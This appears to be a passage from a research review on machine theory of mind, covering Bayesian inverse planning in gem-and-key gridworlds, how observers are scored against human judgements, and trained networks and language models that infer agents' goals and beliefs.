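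Asking about both goals and beliefs is worthwhile because an observer can get one right without the other. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) reports a similar result for newer language models on a different task, in which a model records what agents believe and chooses a source of information. A GPT model made 183 correct choices, but its record of beliefs contained errors in 70 of those cases. A Gemini model made 188 correct choices, with errors in its record in 11 cases.

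### Walking past the nearer box

A small example shows how the observer updates both unknowns at once. A player walks along a corridor. Box 1 is in an alcove on the way, and box 2 is in another alcove further on. One of the boxes holds a blue key, and the player knows which. A red gem lies in the open at the far end, and a blue gem is behind a blue door. The observer starts by assigning a probability of one quarter to each combination of the gem the player wants and the box that holds the key.

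At each alcove the player can turn in or walk on, and a wrong choice adds two moves. With the Boltzmann parameter at 1, the player makes the right choice with probability 0.88. Walking past box 1 is right for three of the four combinations and wrong only if the player wants blue and the key is in box 1. The table shows the posteriors after the player walks past box 1, and then after it turns in at box 2.

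| Goal and location of the key | At the start | After passing box 1 | After turning in at box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem, box 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Red gem, box 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Blue gem, box 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Blue gem, box 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

After the first move, there is a 0.64 probability that the player wants the red gem and also a 0.64 probability that it believes the key is in box 2. Both conclusions are weak because either the desire or the belief could explain the move on its own. If the observer learned that the player wanted the blue gem, the probability that it believes the key is in box 2 would rise to 0.88. If the observer learned that the player wanted the red gem, that probability would fall back to 0.5, because a player who wants the red gem doesn't need a key.

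The second move changes the likely goal. Blue rises from 0.36 to 0.80, and box 2 from 0.64 to 0.84. (The 0.06 in the third row assumes that a player who has passed the right box is equally likely to turn in or walk on at the wrong one.)

### Not knowing and believing falsely

An agent that doesn't know where the key is spreads its probability over several boxes, while an agent with a false belief puts most of its probability on a box that doesn't hold the key, so they usually behave differently. In the corridor, a player who wants the blue gem and has no idea which box holds the key should look in box 1 first, because it is on the way. If the player wants blue, walking past box 1 is therefore evidence against ignorance. It fits a firm belief that the key is in box 2, whether or not that belief is true.

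If the player can be wrong, the observer must also keep the player's belief separate from the facts. Suppose the player always has a firm belief about which box holds the key, but is right only three times in four. After it walks past box 1, the probability that it believes the key is in box 2 is still 0.64, but the probability that the key is there is only 0.57. If the player's beliefs were no better than chance, the observer would learn nothing about the boxes from the player's moves, and the probability that the key is in box 2 would stay at one half.

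In the first eighteen gem scenes, only the observer lacks information, so the scenes don't test whether it can recognize ignorance or false belief in the player. They do test joint inference, but an observer could pass them without representing a belief that differs from the world, which is the ability the Sally story was designed to detect.

The food-truck scenes let observers infer both beliefs and desires, but don't separate them sharply. A student who goes round the building may be fairly sure that the Mexican truck is there, or may think there is only a modest chance but like Mexican food very much. Turning back shows that he was disappointed, but not that he had been certain. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people might also describe his immediate aim as finding out what was parked there. Their model doesn't represent such goals separately, but it predicts that an agent will go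 and look when looking serves its desires.

The follow-up study of the gem puzzle tests ignorance and false belief, with sentences about what the player believed at the start as well as what it believes now. To check these sentences, the program needs the probabilities in the player's own belief as well as the contents of the boxes. "Believes" requires a high enough probability, and "might" requires a lower one. A grammar restricts the language model's translations to well-formed formulas. The program's ratings correlated well with people's, including for claims about knowledge, uncertainty and false belief, and did so better than those of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, which newer models have since replaced. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to recover false beliefs, using simulated walkers who wrongly think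 that some places are closed.

These inferences all assume that agents act on their beliefs, but language-model agents may not. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid with a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An observer using inverse planning would infer that the model thought the way was clear.

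Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. The model often chose a worse action than the best one given its estimated beliefs, and reasoning before acting narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The estimate is rough, because after reasoning the method identified the agent's exact square only 13% of the time. The reports about walls are also imperfect evidence, since they came from separate queries and the model may not have used the same information when it moved. In the earlier study of this model by Arghal and colleagues, many wrong moves would have been right if the map had been as the model misread it. Some of its errors may therefore reflect false beliefs, while others go against information it has, and an observer who sees only the moves can't tell the two kinds of error apart.

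## Collecting human judgements and scoring an answer

In the example with three gems and one key, the agent first steps left, away from the red gem and towards a key that can open either the blue gem's door or the yellow gem's. Suppose one observer then gives red a probability of 0.05, blue 0.90 and yellow 0.05, while another gives 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. Researchers could judge these answers against the agent's true goal, the posterior of an ideal observer, or the average judgement of people who watched the same step. These three standards often lead to the same choice of best answer late in a scene, but they can lead to different choices after this first step.

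The easiest way to score an answer is to compare it with the agent's true goal, because the designer usually chose that goal. If the goal is blue, the first observer did better, but only by luck, since nothing in the scene favoured blue over yellow.

Scoring an answer against the ideal observer's posterior, or reference answer, rewards the right amount of doubt. Here the reference answer is 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, so the second observer is correct whichever gem the agent wants. But this standard is only as good as its assumptions. If the Boltzmann parameter were 0.2 instead of 1, the reference answer would be 0.25, 0.37 and 0.37, and the second observer would be overconfident too.

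Scoring an observer against the average human judgement rewards it for resembling people, even when people are wrong. Human judgements can also expose a bad reference answer. When an agent locked itself out of reach of the red gem, people still inferred red, while the Boltzmann model moved towards yellow. In their 2025 study of changed key rules, Ying and colleagues used human judgements as the standard because they think probabilistic social reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer. That is true of a single early pause, where knowing which gem the agent wanted doesn't tell us how sure an observer should have been. Over many scenes, though, the true goals show whether an observer's probabilities are too high or too low.

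### Scoring against the true goal

The table gives several scores for each observer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the observer ranks the true gem first, counting a two-way tie as half. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true gem. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the observer's probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true gem and 0 for the others. Lower is better for log loss and the Brier score. The averages assume blue and yellow are equally likely to be the goal.

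| Measure | First observer, goal is blue | First observer, goal is yellow | First observer, average | Second observer, either goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the true gem | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.47 |
| Log loss | 0.11 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.02 | 1.72 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

If blue is the goal, the first observer scores best on every measure. On average, it does clearly worse on log loss and the Brier score, but not on the other two measures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported those other two in their accuracy tests, so those results provide little evidence about overconfidence.

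Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define this to mean that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting exactly the probabilities they believe. Brier proposed his score in 1950 as one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Scoring by the average probability assigned to the true gem is easy to play, because an observer gets the best expected score by putting all its probability on the gem it thinks most likely.

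Even a proper score is unreliable with too few scenes. With one scene like this, the first observer has an even chance of a lower log loss than the second. With sixteen, its loss is lower only if blue is the goal in at least thirteen, which has a probability of about 1%. These probabilities hold if the designer picked blue and yellow equally often. If the designer tends to hide the goal behind the furthest door, any observer that tends to guess that door will score better.

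Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose the reference answer is right, so red is the goal 6% of the time. An observer that gives red a probability of 0 and the other two goals 0.50 each has a better expected Brier score than one that gives red 0.20 and the others 0.40 each. But the first observer's expected log loss is infinite, because it gave red no chance.

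Researchers can avoid infinite losses by setting a minimum probability, or floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a floor of 0.001 and proves that the log score is then no longer proper. Once a gem's probability is below the floor, the observer can move what remains to another gem without penalty. The distortion is small with a floor this low, but the floor also sets the loss for a confident mistake, which is 6.9 at 0.001 and 4.6 at 0.01. That difference can change a ranking if one observer often answers with zeros.

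### Asking people for probabilities

Alanqary and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial and four comprehension questions, then showed them sixteen scenes in random order. A tutorial teaches people the rules and what kind of agent to expect, so its wording can affect how they interpret a detour. Comprehension questions screen out people who misread the rules, which makes the data cleaner, but the average judgement then represents careful readers rather than people in general.

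Choosing by hand where to pause the animation may also influence answers. If it stops just after the agent picks up a key, people may take the stop as a hint that the key matters.

At each pause, Alanqary and colleagues asked participants to tick the gem or gems they thought most likely. They divided the probability equally among the ticked gems, and treated "I don't know" as an equal chance for every gem. With three gems, this allows only seven different answers. Someone who gives blue and yellow a probability of 0.47 each and the third gem 0.06 will probably tick blue and yellow, which is converted to 0.50 each and 0 for the third. Someone who thinks blue is slightly more likely than yellow may tick only blue, which is converted to certainty. Averaging over eighteen people restores intermediate values, but these partly measure how many people ticked a gem rather than how sure each person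 was.

Ying and colleagues instead asked people to rate each gem from 0 ("extremely unlikely") to 100 ("extremely likely"), then divided each rating by the total. This records slight preferences but tends to understate strong ones. With four gems, rating the favourite 100 and the others 10 gives the favourite a probability of only 0.77. Dividing by the total also removes the difference between rating every gem 10 and rating every gem 90.

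Payment can distort answers as well. To encourage accurate guesses, Alanqary and colleagues awarded points in proportion to the probability a participant gave the true gem, and paid a dollar for every ten points. But participants can raise this score by being overconfident. A participant who thinks blue has a 60% chance and yellow 40% expects 0.6 points from ticking blue alone and 0.5 from ticking both. Ticking two gems never pays more on average than ticking the more likely one, although a cautious person might tick both to avoid scoring nothing. Paying by the Brier score would remove the incentive to be overconfident if people could enter any probabilities they liked. Ying and colleagues paid a flat $15 an hour, which gives people no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence, but also none to think hard.

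Researchers then decide whose answers to leave out. Alanqary and colleagues removed anyone who failed at least two comprehension questions or guessed indiscriminately and earned fewer than ten points. Points depend on the true goals, so the threshold moves the human standard closer to the true-goal standard. Someone who understood the rules but consistently misjudged the failed plans could fall below it. Ying and colleagues excluded 13 people who gave every option a high rating. Some of them were probably not paying attention, but someone who reads "likely" as "possible" might answer the same way in an ambiguous scene. Excluding such people makes the average ratings differ more between options.

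### Comparing an observer with the average person

Most studies of the puzzle compare an observer with people by Pearson's correlation, r. For each gem at each pause, let x be the observer's probability and y the average human one, and let x̄ and ȳ be their means over the whole test. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

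A correlation is perfect when the points lie on any rising straight line, so it can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. For example, an observer that took people's average answers and moved each one halfway towards one third would turn 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47 into 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and 0.94 into 0.64. Its correlation with people would be 1, but it would never give any gem more than 0.67, so an assistant that relied on it and waited until it was 90% sure would never help anyone. Also reporting the average distance between the two sets of probabilities would reveal this problem. Correlations can also be high because most pauses are easy, as with the crude rule in the 2009 experiment.

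A correlation computed from eighteen people's judgements would be slightly different with another eighteen. Researchers estimate how much it would vary using the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from their own participants, usually with replacement so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and compute r again. Alanqary and colleagues did this 500 times and took the range that covered 95% of the results, which gave 0.87 ± 0.04 for their full model. Their appendix describes the draws as "without replacement", which would return the same people every time if the samples were full size. The interval doesn't account for the choice of scenes, and with only sixteen of them, using a different set could easily change the correlation more than using different people.

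The noise ceiling is meant to show how high a model's correlation with human answers could go. To estimate it, researchers split the participants into two halves, average the answers within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. In the five versions of the puzzle that Ying and colleagues tested, these correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.80. They describe their model, which scored 0.74 to 0.79, as roughly at the ceiling.

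A model can score above this noise ceiling. In the two-player version, OpenAI's o3 reached 0.81 against a ceiling of 0.73. This is possible because the ceiling compares the averages of two halves of the participants, which are noisier than the full-sample averages used to score a model. If the two halves have equal and independent noise and correlate at r, a model that matched the noise-free averages exactly would correlate with the full-sample averages at √(2r ÷ (1 + r)), which is 0.92 when r is 0.73. By this estimate, both o3 and the researchers' model had room to improve. The published data for the food-truck and astronaut tasks contain only average ratings, which aren't enough to compute a noise ceiling.

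*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how noisy human answers can make a model seem closer to people than it is. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, agreement among people was 0.70, on a scale that corrects for chance, and agreement between a language model and the majority of people was 0.72. On the 58% of questions where every person gave the same answer, the model's agreement was only 0.83, against 1.00 for people. Part of that gap arises because the researchers selected those questions for perfect human agreement, and an additional person would probably also have scored below 1.00. Their advice to report clear and contested items separately is still sound. In the gem puzzle, separate scores would show whether an observer matches people after a decisive move or only when everyone is unsure.

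Fitting a model's settings to the same human answers used to judge it, as Alanqary and colleagues did, raises its score further, because the best of many settings will match some chance features of the particular people and scenes. The fitted settings can also reflect quirks of the answer format. If people believe the probabilities are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47 but their sliders flatten these to 0.25, 0.37 and 0.37, the best-fitting Boltzmann parameter will be 0.2 instead of 1, and people will seem to expect careless agents. Fitting on some scenes and testing on others prevents the first problem but not the second, because the sliders flatten answers in every scene.

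### What human data a benchmark needs

The average of participants' judgements can describe an opinion that none of them holds. If half are sure of blue and half are sure of yellow, each colour averages 0.50, the same as if everyone thought the two equally likely. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) compare such disagreement to The Dress, a photograph that people confidently see in different colours. They want benchmarks to keep the whole distribution of answers and test whether a model reproduces it. That requires about as many samples from the model as there are participants, but the study of changed key rules averaged only three samples from each language model.

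They distinguish human-like systems from human-level ones. A human-level observer is right as often as people are, while a human-like one is also unsure when people are and makes similar mistakes. To support a claim that a system is human-like, they recommend collecting answers from enough real people, recording how sure each person is, basing the tasks on a theory of the ability being tested, and keeping ambiguous items.

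The paper tested 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks on 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 82% for BigToM, a set of stories about beliefs and actions, and 53% for a set of ambiguous social stories. Official answers are therefore a poor substitute for human data, though these figures don't show whether the answer key or the participants were wrong. Agreement on judging supportive remarks was 45%, which the paper calls below chance, but it sorted those answers into three categories, so chance is nearer 33%.

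Participants rated their confidence separately from their answer, and many were highly confident in a rating near the middle of the scale. The gem puzzle could include the same confidence question. Someone who has worked out that blue and yellow are equally likely may answer 0.50 for each, but so may someone who has lost track of the keys, and only the first person's answer is a useful standard. Ying and colleagues also warn that people may disagree because they read the question differently. In the gem puzzle, someone may give an unusual answer just because they think keys are reusable.

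Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Position*, though not in direct reply. They say researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests, because psychologists calibrate those tests on people and nobody has shown that they measure the same trait in a machine. In their view, similar average scores are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait. This counts against inferring from a high correlation that a model has a human theory of mind, but less against the narrower claim that its answers resemble people's, which is all Ying and colleagues mean by human-like. Ying and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether theories of human abilities carry over to machines. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, also distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation behind them.

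Sühr and colleagues also ask whether a model should count as one individual or as a population, and what counts as a good score depends on the answer. In the two-player puzzle, each participant saw 16 of the 30 scenes, so only about ten people judged each scene. With that few judges and a split-half correlation of 0.73, a typical participant would correlate with the average of the others at only about 0.5. A model that scores 0.8 is therefore much closer to the average than most people are. This makes it unusually typical if it stands in for one person, but a model that stands in for a population must also reproduce the disagreement between people.

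## Systems trained to read goals from behaviour

Most of the observers so far rely on a model of the agent that a researcher wrote by hand. The alternative is to train a neural network on the trajectories of many agents to predict what each one does next. What an agent does depends on what it wants and what it knows, so a network that predicts well may pick up information about both. A trained network also answers faster than inverse planning, which searches for plans each time it judges a scene. The network does most of its computation during training and then answers in a single pass, an approach called amortised inference.

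### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, set the pattern for later work with a network called ToMnet. It has three parts, which train together:

- The *character net* reads the agent's past episodes in other mazes, turns each into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. The result summarises what kind of agent this is.
- The *mental state net* reads the current episode so far, along with the character summary, and produces a second summary of what the agent may have in mind now.
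- The *prediction net* combines both summaries with the current state of the maze. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action, for which objects the agent will take, and for where it will spend its time.

Training adjusts all three parts to raise the probability that the network assigns to the agents' actual actions. The trained weights work like a prior over agents in general, and the character summary works like a posterior about one agent. In the simplest experiment, each agent moved at random, with its own fixed probabilities for each action, and ToMnet's predictions came close to those of exact Bayesian inference. The predictions got worse when the researchers tested the network on agents that were either more or less predictable than those it had trained on. A network trained on a mixture of two populations predicted both well.

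The next agents had goals. They moved through mazes of 11 by 11 squares with four coloured objects, and each agent strongly preferred one object and planned the best route to it. After observing one of an agent's past episodes, ToMnet could predict which object that agent would take in a new maze. The researchers then made walking very costly for a fifth of the agents, so those agents usually took the nearest object. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way for an object would do so again, and that one that had taken the nearest object would take a nearby one next time too, whatever its colour. Nobody had programmed this trade-off between effort and preference into the network.

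A third group of agents were themselves neural networks, and some couldn't see the maze at all. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured what each part of ToMnet contributed by training versions that lacked that part and testing them on agents not used in training. The table gives the log loss, where lower is better.

| Parts included | Next action | Which objects the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 |
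| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Almost all the improvement in ToMnet's predictions of the object came from past episodes. Its success is therefore mostly evidence that it can recognise an agent's preferences from earlier choices, which is easier than inferring a goal from a half-finished plan. The gem puzzle usually requires the harder inference, because the observer meets each agent once and sees only its current moves.

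### The false-belief experiment

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test. The agent sees only the cells within two of its own. It passes its favourite object, a blue square, on the way to a star that it must reach first. When it steps on the star, the objects sometimes swap places. If the agent is still close enough to see this, it becomes much less likely to turn back towards the blue square's old position. If it is too far away, it turns back as it would have without a swap. ToMnet, which received the whole maze including the swap, predicted both patterns, even when its training episodes had contained no swaps.

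A network could get much of this right without representing beliefs, by learning that distant events rarely affect an agent's next move. ToMnet's errors fit that explanation fairly well, since it predicted that a swap's effect would decline gradually with distance, while the real agents had a sharp limit. In a harder version, the agents had different fields of view, and ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each could see. It predicted that short-sighted agents would miss more swaps, so it wasn't applying the same distance rule to every agent, but it could still have learned a separate rule for each kind.

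The researchers also wanted the network to state what an agent believed. They trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports from behaviour. It learned to do this, including for false beliefs. But the reports didn't affect what the agents did, and the method needs agents whose beliefs are recorded. Rabinowitz and colleagues say it probably won't scale in this form.

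*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to a gridworld with keys and doors. Each agent fetches the key of its favourite colour and takes it to the matching door. The paper's network, Trait-ToM, uses past episodes to set some of the weights of its prediction net, whereas ToMnet only gives its prediction net a summary of them. The researchers tested both networks on identifying whether an agent was currently searching for something, walking to it or picking it up. For agents that searched sensibly, Trait-ToM was right 82% of the time and ToMnet 76%.

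Those figures come from training on all 32 kinds of agent mixed together. When the networks were trained on one kind at a time, with the random searchers last or first, accuracy fell to between 47% and 56%. The order of the training data therefore made far more difference than the choice of network. In a test where a door moved while the agent was away, both networks' predictions correlated with the agents' actual changes in behaviour at 0.85 or more, and Trait-ToM's correlation was slightly higher. More agents also reached their doors with helpers that used either network's predictions than without help.

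### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

ToMnet's summaries are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so nobody can change the belief the network attributes to an agent and observe the effect. Doering and colleagues addressed this in November 2026 with a network that has labelled outputs for beliefs and desires. Their simulated walkers travel between 24 places of six types, such as places to eat or study. Each walker has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed.

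The network estimates the walker's preferences from ten past trips. It estimates which places the walker thinks are closed by comparing these trips with five recent ones, since someone who stops going to a favourite café may believe it has shut. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current path. Information from past trips can reach it only through those estimates, which is why the researchers call the design a bottleneck. The simulator supplies the correct beliefs, preferences and destinations during training.

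They compared it with a Bayesian observer that combines how often the walker has visited each place with a Boltzmann model of its steps. This is a demanding comparison because the simulated walkers take nearly the shortest route, much as the Boltzmann model assumes. They also compared it with a network that had the same inputs and the same training on beliefs and desires, but no bottleneck. The table shows how often each ranked the right destination first. A random guess would be right 4% of the time.

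| Observer | Familiar walkers: half the path, 90%, all | New walkers: half the path, 90%, all |
|---|---|---|
| Network with bottleneck | 36.3%, 58.5%, 55.6% | 36.1%, 60.4%, 56.9% |
| Network without bottleneck | 31.5%, 48.8%, 47.9% | 27.5%, 46.0%, 42.8% |
| Informed Bayesian observer | 34.8%, 67.7%, 93.1% | 40.4%, 71.3%, not given |

At the halfway point, the bottleneck network did slightly better than the Bayesian observer on walkers it had trained on, but worse on new ones. With the whole path visible, it still missed the destination 44% of the time, even though the path ends there. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over all the steps, so the last one has little influence. This weakness comes from the particular design and is little evidence about trained networks in general, but a planner-based observer would be unlikely to have it.

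The bottleneck network's lead over the network without one is also less secure than it appears in the table. When the researchers retrained both networks five times under matched conditions, the one without a bottleneck averaged 25% and the one with a bottleneck averaged 20%. They conclude that the bottleneck's main benefit is that people can inspect and edit what passes through it.

That benefit depends on the outputs being right, and the belief output is weak. Its F1 score for places the walker wrongly thought were closed was 33.3%. F1 is high only if most reported closures are correct and the network finds most of the real ones. Doering and colleagues point out that calling every place open would score zero. But calling every place closed would score about 24%, since roughly 13.5% of the entries are closures. The network is therefore only modestly better than an observer that knows nothing.

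The researchers attribute the low score to the scarcity of false beliefs, because F1 on test data rose from 39% to 52% when they trained and tested with more closures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly 30% of entries in the second setting are closures, so labelling every entry closed would score about 46%. The network's lead over that baseline was smaller than in the first setting.

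### Editing what the network attributes to an agent

To test the desire output, the researchers paused each walk halfway and replaced the estimated preferences with those typical of a different type of destination, changing nothing else. For example, if a walker seemed to be going to class, the researchers substituted the preferences of someone looking for food. On average, the probability of the substituted type rose by about 15 percentage points for familiar walkers and 13 for new ones. A cruder edit, which put all the preference on one type of place, raised the probability by about 34 points for familiar walkers and 33 for new ones.

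Editing beliefs had much less effect. The researchers marked the walker's true destination as closed and the other places of that type as open. The probability the network gave the true destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because walkers in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed. The effect for familiar walkers also became statistically borderline once the analysis accounted for repeated trips by the same walker. Removing the belief output changed the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the network had learned not to rely on it.

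Doering and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether an edit predicts what a walker would do. They gave a simulated walker the same edited belief or desire and let the simulator choose its new destination. The network's first choice matched the simulator's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and how common closures were. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47% of cases. Both kinds of edit did better than chance, and changes of desire did best when the training data had contained many closures. For now, someone could use this network to estimate roughly what a walker with different tastes would do, but could not rely on it to predict how the walker would respond to news of a closure.

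### Training without labels

Doering and colleagues could train on beliefs and desires because their simulator recorded them. Nobody has such records for real people. *MindZero*, published in June 2026, describes a way to train a multimodal language model, one that takes images as well as text, without them. The model reads an agent's actions so far and writes down several possible goals with a probability for each. A separate program then works out how likely the observed actions would be under each goal, and the model earns a reward of

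R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

Here gᵢ is a proposed goal, qᵢ is the probability the model gives it, and P(gᵢ) is its prior. The first sum favours goals that make the actions likely and have a high prior. The last term rewards spreading the probability over several goals.

For a fixed list of goals, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior. In the earlier example with three gems and one key, the posterior after the agent takes one step to the left is 0.06 for red and 0.47 each for blue and yellow. Giving these probabilities earns −0.47, while giving one third for each gem earns −0.79 and certainty about blue earns −1.23. Training generates many answers to each scene and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so the model learns to hedge when hedging is correct, without being told which gem the agent wanted.

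The researchers used a simulated household and Construction, the gridworld in which a simulated person joins two coloured blocks. The questions offered two choices, so guessing would score 50%. In the assistance tests, a helper acted on the model's inferences. The score is the speed-up, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. The trained models started from small versions of Qwen3 with about four billion parameters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had no special training, and newer models have since replaced both.

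| Model | Grid questions | Household questions | Grid speed-up | Household speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3, untrained | 37.7% | 42.8% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Small Qwen3, trained | 95.0% | 72.7% | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 17.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.7% on the grid questions, better than Flash but worse than the small trained model. The best result on the household questions was 80.2%, from AutoToM, a slower system that uses a language model, here Gemini 3 Flash, to build and run a Bayesian model for each question. When AutoToM and the trained model both used the same small Qwen3, AutoToM took almost a hundred times as much computation on the grid questions and scored 49.3%.

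The untrained model scored well below chance on the grid questions, so it must have been systematically misreading the picture or the answer format. Part of the gain from training probably came from fixing that. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero on grid assistance because they changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. They also lacked a hint in the trained model's instructions, which said that the person always fetches the nearer block first. The study doesn't report how the larger models would have done with that hint.

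Two parts of the reward mattered a great deal in the household. Removing the term for spreading probability cut the speed-up from 19.1% to 5.2%, because the model committed to a goal too early. Allowing only one proposed goal at a time cut it to 10.3%. Removing the prior cut it by only about two percentage points, but let the model earn a high reward by proposing a goal that includes every object in the kitchen, since such a goal makes any action look sensible.

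In a test where twelve students each did four household tasks on a computer, the trained model gave a speed-up of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the untrained model and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The result is encouraging because the model had trained only on simulated people.

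The method needs no labels, but it still relies on a model of the agent. In the gridworld, the program that scores each goal is a hand-built planner, and in the household it is a language model with 235 billion parameters. The small model learns any assumptions about how people act that are built into that program. For instance, if the planner never wastes a key, the small model will probably have trouble with agents that do.

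### Infants and networks on the same scenes

A network can predict the behaviour of its training population well and still lack expectations that infants have. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six tasks that use short silent animations of simple shapes in a gridworld. In each task, the observer watches an agent behave consistently in eight videos, then sees one ending that fits the agent's goal and one that doesn't. The researchers measured infants' surprise by looking time and networks' surprise by the largest error in predicting the next move or video frame.

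The main experiment included 58 eleven-month-olds, though not all did every task. The three networks followed ToMnet's design and had been trained on thousands of videos of similar agents. Infants reliably looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks. In one, an agent that had always gone to the same object went to the other after the two objects swapped places. In the other task, an agent that had walked efficiently around obstacles took the same detour after the obstacles were gone.

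All three networks expected the efficient agent to stay efficient, more strongly than the infants did. But none expected the agent to keep choosing the same object. One expected it to return to the same place, and the other two had no clear expectation. The networks failed this most basic test of whether an observer attributes a goal, even though they had accurately predicted what agents would do in their training tasks. In those tasks, agents consistently chose one of two objects, but both objects were always close by. The networks seem to have learned to predict the choice in that setting without learning that it would carry over to others.

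In another task, similar to the gem puzzle, an agent repeatedly fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object. In later scenes, the barrier is either gone or out of the way, so an observer that understands what the key is for should expect the agent to go straight to the object. Infants did not expect this, perhaps because they had never used anything like the key. The networks appeared to succeed when the barrier was gone, but failed when it was still on the screen and out of the way. They had probably learned to associate the sight of a barrier with a trip to the key.

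Stojnić and colleagues also measured how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants' across all six tasks. A dummy observer that was never surprised matched the infants' pattern more closely than any of the networks did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the infants showed no reliable surprise in four of the tasks, which favours an observer with no expectations. The networks were also small ones from 2023, trained on a few kinds of scene, and a larger or more varied training set might have produced the missing expectation.

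If a designer changes what a key opens, a hand-built inverse planner will take the new rule into account in the next scene, though it will have to search more. A network like ToMnet would need new trajectories from agents that follow the new rule. But it can learn habits that no researcher specified. For example, ToMnet sorted one group of agents into two clusters that its designers hadn't known about. They then found that some agents explored by following the wall on their left and others the wall on their right.

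## Language models given the puzzle directly

A researcher can write the puzzle's rules into a prompt for a general-purpose language model, attach the scene and ask how likely each gem is to be the goal. The model needs no hand-built planner and no training on the puzzle, and when the rules change, the researcher only has to change the prompt.

The newest scores are for tasks related to the puzzle. In the Construction tests that *MindZero* reported in June 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did well but GPT-5.2 did no better than chance.

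In September, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a much broader comparison, *CogGym*, in which they gave 50 language models the same instructions and materials as the human participants in 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning, including theory of mind. They scored each model by R², the square of its correlation r with the average human responses. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments in text, 0.58 on still images (an r of about 0.76) and 0.43 on video. The human averages were reliable enough that a model could have scored above 0.9.

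These averages hide large differences between experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the original participants about as well as a new group of thirty people did (0.81 versus 0.80) on an image experiment from a 2020 paper about how people infer costs and rewards from actions. It scored only 0.35 on another image experiment by the same lead author, while new participants scored 0.77. On a 2023 text experiment by Ying, probably the obstacle course described in words, it scored 0.70 and new participants scored 0.82. A model's overall average is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the gem puzzle.

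In June 2025, Ying and colleagues gave the puzzle directly to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 as part of their study of changed key rules. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores don't measure how well current models do.

### Pictures, text grids and coordinates

An observer that reasons perfectly will still give a wrong answer if it misreads the scene. In the earlier example with three gems and one key, the agent steps left, towards the key and away from the red gem. An observer that wrongly placed the key on the right would see this step as a mistake no matter which gem the agent wanted, so it would leave the probability of each gem at one third. An observer that did not know agents have goals would give the same answer. The format of the scene affects how often observers misread it.

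People see pictures or animations, so giving a model the same pictures allows a closer comparison. The model then has to find the walls, tell keys from doors and, if it receives separate frames, notice what changed between them. A single picture with the path drawn on it, as in the Construction tests, removes the need to compare frames. Across all the models Wu and colleagues tested, the average R² fell from 0.39 for text to 0.29 for images and 0.14 for video. However, each format was tested in separate experiments, so differences in the questions may account for part of the drop.

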